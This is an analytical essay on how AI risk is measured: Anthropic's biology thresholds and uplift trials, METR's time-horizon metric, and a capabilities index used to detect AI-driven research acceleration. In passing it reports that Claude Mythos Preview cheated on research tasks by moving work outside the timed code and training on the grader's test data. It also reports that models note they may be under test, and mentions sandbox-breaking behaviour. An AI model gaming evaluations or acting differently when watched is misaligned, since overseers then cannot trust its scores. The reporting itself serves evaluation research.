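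| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Judged crossed | Judged not crossed under a new definition, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Biology safeguards on the public version | Judged not crossed |

The safeguards in the middle column are therefore poor evidence of what a model can do. For more than a year, they mostly showed that Anthropic could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Mythos 5.1 was the first model that Anthropic plainly said had CB-1 capabilities.

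Anthropic also has "rule-in" evaluations, which set a higher bar and are meant to detect when a model has a dangerous ability. On two long virology tasks, for example, a score below 50% rules out the ASL-3 ability and a score above 80% suggests the model has it. Anthropic reported scores of 84.5% and 91.2% for Opus 4.5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh these results with all the other evidence before making the decision.

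Anthropic changed its upper threshold, CB-2, as models approached it. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The definition of CB-2 at the time was similar, but also required that the weapons be novel and exceptionally destructive. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced an updated threshold. The Russian technology site iXBT called the change a softening in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). It reported that CB-2 had covered models that significantly help attackers, and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise.

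Anthropic gave its reason for the change in April, before Mythos 5 came out. It wrote that the old definition, read literally, already applied to many models because they make expert teams more productive in general. A threshold that any good research assistant meets is not much use. Still, "not crossed" meant something different in September than it had in June, and Anthropic changed the definition when its own models were close to the threshold.

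For CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on expert opinion. It asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. A median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1, and a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts would be a sign of CB-2. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. If a third of all such experts would have given a 4, the chance that none of twelve did would be less than 1%, so the sample was large enough to test the CB-2 threshold. It is harder to know whether ratings from a guided exercise predict what a determined team could achieve.

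*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it objects that the determination relies heavily on the subjective judgement of a few people, with only three experts giving feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability. They estimate that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

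Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models write that they may be in a test more often than other recent ones do.

### Uplift trials and a line at two

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. An uplift trial tests danger more directly than a quiz because it measures what people produce. For the upper threshold, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology procedure. One group had a model and the internet, and the other had only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme. Anthropic divides the first group's average score by the second's, so an uplift of 2 means the group with the model scored twice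 as high on average.

Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided that an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the assisted group's protocols, would be an important signal of growing ability. A critical failure is a mistake that would probably ruin the procedure, and the marking scheme lists 18. The uplift was 1.32 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Protocols written with Opus 4.5 contained 5.8 critical failures on average, so the model reached neither threshold, though it came very close on uplift.

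A result of 1.97 is practically useless for telling whether the true uplift is above or below 2. The Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without. Suppose individual scores, which run from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.15. The assisted group averaged 0.668, so the control group must have averaged 0.668 / 1.97, or 0.34. The relative standard error of the uplift is then

√[(0.15² / 10) / 0.668² + (0.15² / 11) / 0.34²] ≈ 0.15

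which gives a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 2.6. The spread of 0.15 is invented, but any plausible figure gives a wide range. To narrow the margin to 0.1 either way, Anthropic would need about 350 biologists in each group. The same arithmetic means that the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 could easily be chance.

An uplift figure also depends on how well people do without the model. Groups had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the control group's average score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. Each model appropriately had its own control group. But the score can't exceed 1, so if a control group averaged 0.5, no model could produce an uplift above 2.

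In the next trial, people using Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, below the 0.61 that Anthropic now gave for Opus 4.5, which it had first published as 0.668. With the same control group, that revision alone would lower the uplift for Opus 4.5 from 1.97 to about 1.8. Critical failures rose to 6.6. Weaker biology knowledge is unlikely to explain the lower score, since Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the VCT and was the first Claude model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology test. Its users had three days instead of four, and with about ten people per group, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.09.

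In the same report, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the warning threshold from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8, because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory. Two months later, Anthropic reported that protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have triggered the old warning but was well above the new threshold.

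The stricter line is defensible because a protocol with four fatal mistakes won't work, and Anthropic moved the line before it had the Mythos Preview result. But the old line was meant only to indicate that models were improving, and it would have done so correctly. Participants using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, which had only the internet, although none of the Mythos Preview users produced a complete protocol.

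### Novices in a real laboratory

All these trials end with a written document. Anthropic stresses that there would still be a large gap between even a perfect protocol and its execution, since the procedure is difficult for experts too. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, such as how to recognise that cells look unhealthy. Experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, though some thought people overstate it as a barrier.

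In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble a virology workflow. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, and their main measure was how many people completed the core set of tasks.

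The completion rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, or about four people compared with five. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or on any of the five individual tasks.

The secondary results, however, slightly favor the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. The probability that this effect was positive ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

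So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers. Because so few people finished, it is much weaker evidence about smaller effects. A rough 95% range for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group, so the data are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate.

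The result is striking because models had already far outscored experts on the VCT. In SecureBio's original study, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. But each VCT question describes the problem clearly, while a novice at a bench has to notice the problem, describe it accurately, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. Specialists who worked with Mythos Preview reported that it tended to elaborate on flawed ideas without challenging them. Without an expert's ability to spot the flaw, a beginner might spend weeks on such an idea.

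Improving a single skill also helps less when a project has many steps. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or 8%. An assistant that raises one step to 95% increases this only to 12%, while one that raises every step to 72% increases it to 19%. A knowledge test may detect the first assistant, but the second is more worrying, and modest improvements on every step are hard to confirm in a trial of 153 people.

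Hong and colleagues' result doesn't carry over to later models. Mythos 5.2 came out 15 months after the trial ended, and people have had more practice with AI since then. The trial also involved novices, so it is relevant to CB-1 and to OpenAI's High level but has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns teams that already have expertise. Finding out whether current models help novices would require repeating the trial, and newer models would probably be out by the time the results appeared.

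### Acting early on weak evidence

If mid-2025 models gave novices little help, the safeguards on Opus 4 may have been a false alarm. Supporters of early action can accept that because, as with a low cut-off for depression screening, they would rather have many false alarms than miss a real case, which here could be a pandemic. If a disaster would do 10,000 times as much harm as a year of filtering, filters that reliably prevented it would be worth having even if the yearly risk were only 1 in 5,000. Waiting for firm evidence would also mean delaying safeguards until a slow trial finished or an attack occurred.

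In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. That description can also cover legitimate research with dangerous applications, so the episode is weak evidence of either bad intentions or real uplift.

When biology safeguards block harmless requests, biologists are affected most. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because its filters were stopping too much harmless work. The filters still blocked fields such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Researchers can also apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing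 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the version with strong biology safeguards.

A safeguard also has to work after a developer decides to apply it. iXBT reported that biological-weapons filters were switched off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The lapse began in the month Anthropic announced the safeguards for Opus 4, and it affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations. A later search found 1,197 suspicious conversations, most of them from Anthropic's own teams, but no clear malicious use.

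The argument for precaution should apply at least as strongly to the upper threshold, where the possible harm is greater, but Anthropic has treated the two thresholds differently. For the lower one, failing to rule out an ability was enough to trigger safeguards. For the upper one, Anthropic acknowledged with Opus 4.5 that a clear rule-out might soon be difficult or impossible, yet concluded that the model did not need the next level of protection. It had evidence for this, such as the fatal mistakes in the protocols. Still, the burden of proof had shifted from showing that a model was safe to showing that it was dangerous. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model with ASL-3 protections, but that its process was "breaking down" and not on track to give reliable answers for later models.

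In November 2026 Mowshowitz again agreed with the decision, this time that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* show both rapid progress and familiar weaknesses. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

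Mowshowitz worries that each model will look only slightly better than the last until the day someone finds a way around the remaining weaknesses and the risk jumps. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he writes. A year earlier, Anthropic had similarly warned that gradual gains on one of its own tests, a set of creative biology questions, could hide when a model crosses an important threshold. It therefore declined to use those questions as strong evidence that a model was below the upper threshold.

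Mowshowitz also asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had given one possible answer in advance, which was the top rating of 4 from a third of the experts. Each expert works with the model for only a short time, so a team that learned to compensate for a model's poor judgement might gain a great deal from it before that many experts gave it a 4.

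## METR's time horizon as a measure of AI progress

Nobody can say whether 57% on a virology test shows more ability than 80% on a coding benchmark, and a test hard enough for today's models would have been too hard to measure those of 2019. METR addressed both problems by measuring AI ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete about half the time. One chart can therefore include both GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, and recent models, with horizons of about a working week.

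### How METR calculates the horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It used 170 tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours, most of them involving software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the length is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours. Each model then tries each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

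chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's 50% horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t = h. The slope, β, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve using logarithms, which is why going from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.

Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take 4 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The formula makes the odds equal to (h / t)^β, so (h / 15)^β = 4 and (h / 240)^β = 1/4. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^β = 16, so β is 1 and h is 60 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes. Real data never fit the curve exactly, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely.

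A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nearly all the tasks METR uses are technical, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person can do in 2 hours. The people METR times are also new to the problem, as a new employee or a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

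The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time and never solved another third. A model fails many tasks shorter than its horizon and solves some longer ones, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete.

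### How new tasks changed the trend

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, as it describes in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because the old versions were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. That made 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. METR then tested 14 models again:

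| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old tasks and 61 times on the new ones, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from about 4.6 times a year to 6.9. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested the oldest models and had to reuse their old values.

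METR thinks the new tasks are better but measure something slightly different. Testing the same models on both sets at least showed the effect of changing the tasks, much as giving pupils two versions of the NAEP reading test did in 1988. The change in doubling time is also within the original estimate's margin of error.

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, an extra term in the calculation that had made every curve a little too flat. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

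METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

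### Why precision disappears near the top

On most saturated benchmarks, the leading scores bunch together just below 100%. The time horizon has no maximum, so its margin of error grows instead. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. After the statistical correction in March, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that to put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can't do, and few were left.

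A made-up case shows how sensitive the result becomes. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and the suite's ten hardest tasks each take people 16 hours. If the model solves five of the ten, its horizon is 16 hours. If it solves six, the horizon is 30 hours, and if it solves seven, 91 hours. Doing better on the easy tasks can lower the horizon. A model that solved six of the long tasks and 99% of the one-hour tasks would have a horizon of 21 hours instead of 30, because its success rate would fall more steeply as tasks got longer.

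The same thing happens with real data. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Using one slope for all models gives a little over 8 hours, and this option best predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation.

The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon for Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate, though leaked answers could also explain it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks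 found no sign that the model had memorised those machine-learning tasks.

Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the highest time horizons as well. Timings vary so much that METR expects only about 80% of individual attempts to be within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that seem longest are likely to include several whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR has little confidence in the exact size.

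When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." That limit applied to the suite of 228 tasks, and the longer tasks in the November suite should raise it. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's estimate one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers could leave their jobs for a month to do it. Even in the January suite, people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

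### Forecasts and fears about jobs

The original paper extrapolated its trend and predicted that in under five years AI agents would do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Forecasts based on the slower long-run trend have since proved too conservative. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this much too low. Lee expected week-long tasks sometime in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. METR's November result reached that length sooner, although it came from a different set of tasks.

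Other forecasts overestimated the horizon. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted a jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. The article then considered a scenario in which the horizon doubled every month. Seven doublings would give 87 × 2⁷, or 11,136 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The article rightly called this scenario unlikely. If the newer GPT-6 Astra manages about a week of work, even the 87-hour starting point was probably too high.

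The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors also study the chart closely and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest horizon. That gives companies a reason to train for this kind of task, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that success on a few long tasks can raise a model's result considerably. Keeping most of the tasks private makes it harder to train on the answers, but companies can still train models on similar tasks.

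Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complains that many readers took the 2025 study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. METR rejects that reading. Even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do a day's work in every job, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can check. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, partly blames METR, whose blog and social media posts left out qualifications that the technical report had stated carefully.

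### The horizon as a danger level

METR prioritizes testing a model when the result will help it assess the risks of autonomous AI. In pre-release assessments, METR compares the model's time horizon with a level of concern, so the horizon serves as a threshold as well as a trend indicator.

Suppose, for illustration, that level were 40 hours. GPT-5, with a revised interval of about 2 to 8 hours, would be well below it. The best estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, is also below it, but the interval extends to 66 hours, so the test couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

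The same uncertainty matters less for a long-term forecast. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is just over a year of progress. A forecast for the next decade can still be useful if it is off by that much, but a company deciding whether to release a model next week needs a more precise estimate.

Tidy tasks are also less of a problem when the suite is used to rule out danger than when it is used to predict the effect on jobs. As with SWE-bench Verified, it is fairly reassuring if a model fails short, well-described tasks, but if it solves nearly every task in the suite, the results can't rule out much.

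### Tidy tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so artificial that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR itself had already listed many of the ways the tasks differ from real work. A program can score every answer, no task involves interacting with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

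METR answers that the rate of progress seems to carry over to other kinds of work better than the horizon itself. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR also acknowledges that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automated tests scored it.

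Figures from inside AI companies now offer a rough check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of those ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points for each month, but it suggests that the horizon is growing rapidly from a much lower level than the working week measured on the benchmark.

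Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than the figures Naam gets by extrapolating METR's results. Part of the gap arises because, Naam says, an expert in the right field might work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Dividing a 40-hour benchmark horizon by ten gives 4 hours, which is fairly close to the 2.2 hours at OpenAI. The gap at 80% is too large for the difference in speed to explain, so messy work seems to hurt reliability most.

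The November suite is meant to include such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of its tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and wasn't surprised by the results. The exponential trend still holds for tasks that a program can check, but these tests give no reason to assume it holds for judgement.

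### Whose time, and how much success

Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they all took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by varying the times humans take to complete tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes tasks look quicker than they are, and accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to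 47%. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, because long tasks would then look shorter than they should and recent progress would look slower than it was.

A more basic objection is that a task's difficulty for AI doesn't always rise in proportion to the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean that models have improved by the same amount each year.

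The choice of a 50% success rate also affects the measured horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, considers 50% a low bar because unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. Marcus also points out that the suite can still measure plenty of progress at 80% or 95%.

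METR also publishes 80% figures and says they follow a very similar trend to the 50% figures. It doesn't report 99% figures because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but that far from the curve's midpoint, the result depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. The 80% figures also depend on this assumption, to a lesser extent. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% but can double the 80% horizon.

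METR has since tried a measure that does not use a success rate. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Each model was cheaper than people only for budgets below its horizon. An agent can always improve on the record a little more, so the measure is less likely to run out of hard tasks, but METR's estimates come from a single contest.

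## A capabilities index used to detect AI-driven acceleration

METR put models from different years on one scale by timing how long people take to complete tasks. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to do something similar using only benchmark scores, so that analysts can follow progress across the field even after individual benchmarks saturate. In April 2026, Anthropic adapted the index to help determine whether AI had sped up the company's own research enough to cross a safety threshold.

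### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, both in the same units. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between the two:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope, which is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

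Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a harder benchmark have a slope of 1. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so the equation gives it a capability of 1. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2, but only 27% on the hard one. The hard benchmark's difficulty must then be 3, one unit above the middle model's capability. A new model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4, three units above the old model's, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

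With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero because the units are arbitrary. On that scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

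The equation comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed to place people and test questions on the same scale. The Rasch model, which researchers used to check the EDI in Ireland, is a simple example. Item response theory normally uses each person's result on each question, but Ho and colleagues used average scores because only averages are published for many benchmarks. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would make it count for about twice as much, even though no model's answers had changed.

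A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than the index predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A company that improves mainly at coding will therefore seem to progress faster if the index contains more coding benchmarks.

The index can keep rising as long as some of its benchmarks are hard enough, but it becomes less precise when few of them are. In the example, models that score 50% and 51% on the easy benchmark are 0.04 units apart, while models that score 98% and 99% are 0.7 units apart. Near the top, one lucky answer or faulty question can therefore change a model's index score a lot.

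### A test for sudden acceleration

Ho and colleagues also examined whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time, one before a breakpoint and one after it, and divided the second slope by the first. In simulated data with moderate noise, this method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and 54% of the time in the worst conditions.

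Suppose that 10 periods in 100 contain a real acceleration and the method detects all of them. It would also flag about 34 of the other 90, so only 23% of its alarms would be real. The PHQ-9 has the same problem where depression is rare. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

In the real data, the rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Apparently, a better training method can nearly double the pace of progress without AI doing the research.

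### What the companies' thresholds require

AI developers watch for acceleration because better AI could speed up AI research, which would produce still better AI. Safeguards might then fall behind. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the thresholds that three companies set for this risk:

| Company and date of wording | How much faster | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Twice | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | Two years' progress in one |
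| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times | Progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially" | Historical rates | Not specified |

AI also has to be responsible for the acceleration. Anthropic requires only that automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or computing power. OpenAI's wording describes a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in as little as four weeks.

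Anthropic's threshold is based on doubling the rate of progress, which is harder than doubling the amount of research. If AI systems normally become nine times more effective each year through more computing power and better methods, doubling that rate would make them 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year. Twice as many researchers would probably not achieve that. A model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

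Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate of progress and OpenAI's threshold of five times can represent the same amount of extra progress. Working at twice the normal rate for a year gains (2 − 1) × 12, or 12 extra months of progress. Working at five times the normal rate for three months gains (5 − 1) × 3, which is also 12. They therefore propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months. But a company that progressed at three times its normal rate for years would meet Anthropic's condition on speed and never meet OpenAI's.

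The equivalence also depends on reading "several months" as three. If OpenAI meant six, its threshold would require 24 extra months of progress.

### Why the research tasks stopped ruling anything out

Anthropic's earlier system cards included a set of automated research tasks meant to rule out a model's ability to speed up AI research. In one task, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. In another, it had to make a low-level program run faster, and Anthropic judged that a 300-fold speedup would take a person about 40 hours.

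Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold improvement on that program. Like the models just before it, Mythos Preview passed the rule-out mark on all but one of the tasks. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that a model fell short of the threshold. Because each task had a clear goal and an automatic score, passing them also didn't show that a model could do a researcher's job.

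The scores also depended on conditions other than the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 made the low-level program 190 times faster with a standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic later found that results on the training task varied with the type of processor each run used. On fixed hardware, the average speed-up for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 35-fold to 51-fold.

Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. On the training task, it moved the work outside the part of the program the grader timed. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those attempts and had people check the best scores. Such checks matter less when a model fails, because successful cheating would have produced a passing score.

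### The index and the Mythos Preview decision

Once the tasks were saturated, Anthropic instead used the index, which tracked its overall rate of progress, to rule out AI-driven acceleration. It reasoned that such acceleration was unlikely if general progress hadn't sped up, and that if it had, the next step was to find out why.

Anthropic built its own version, the Anthropic ECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks were internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

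To look for acceleration, Anthropic used only its models that had set a new record when they appeared. It fitted two lines, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The later line's slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one's. With so few models, this ratio depended heavily on the breakpoint, which could put it above or below Anthropic's threshold of two.

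So the index could not rule out acceleration. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled its rate of progress, and gave four reasons.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. People involved in the work said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. This is the most relevant of the four reasons, because the threshold depends on what caused the acceleration. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic withheld the details as commercially sensitive research, though it gave external reviewers more information. Researchers can misjudge how much a tool helped them, and interviews about known advances don't cover gains that nobody has explained.

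Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects research done before Mythos Preview existed, so any help from AI came from earlier models. This is correct, but it only makes the slope poor evidence about Mythos Preview, which could still accelerate the next round of research.

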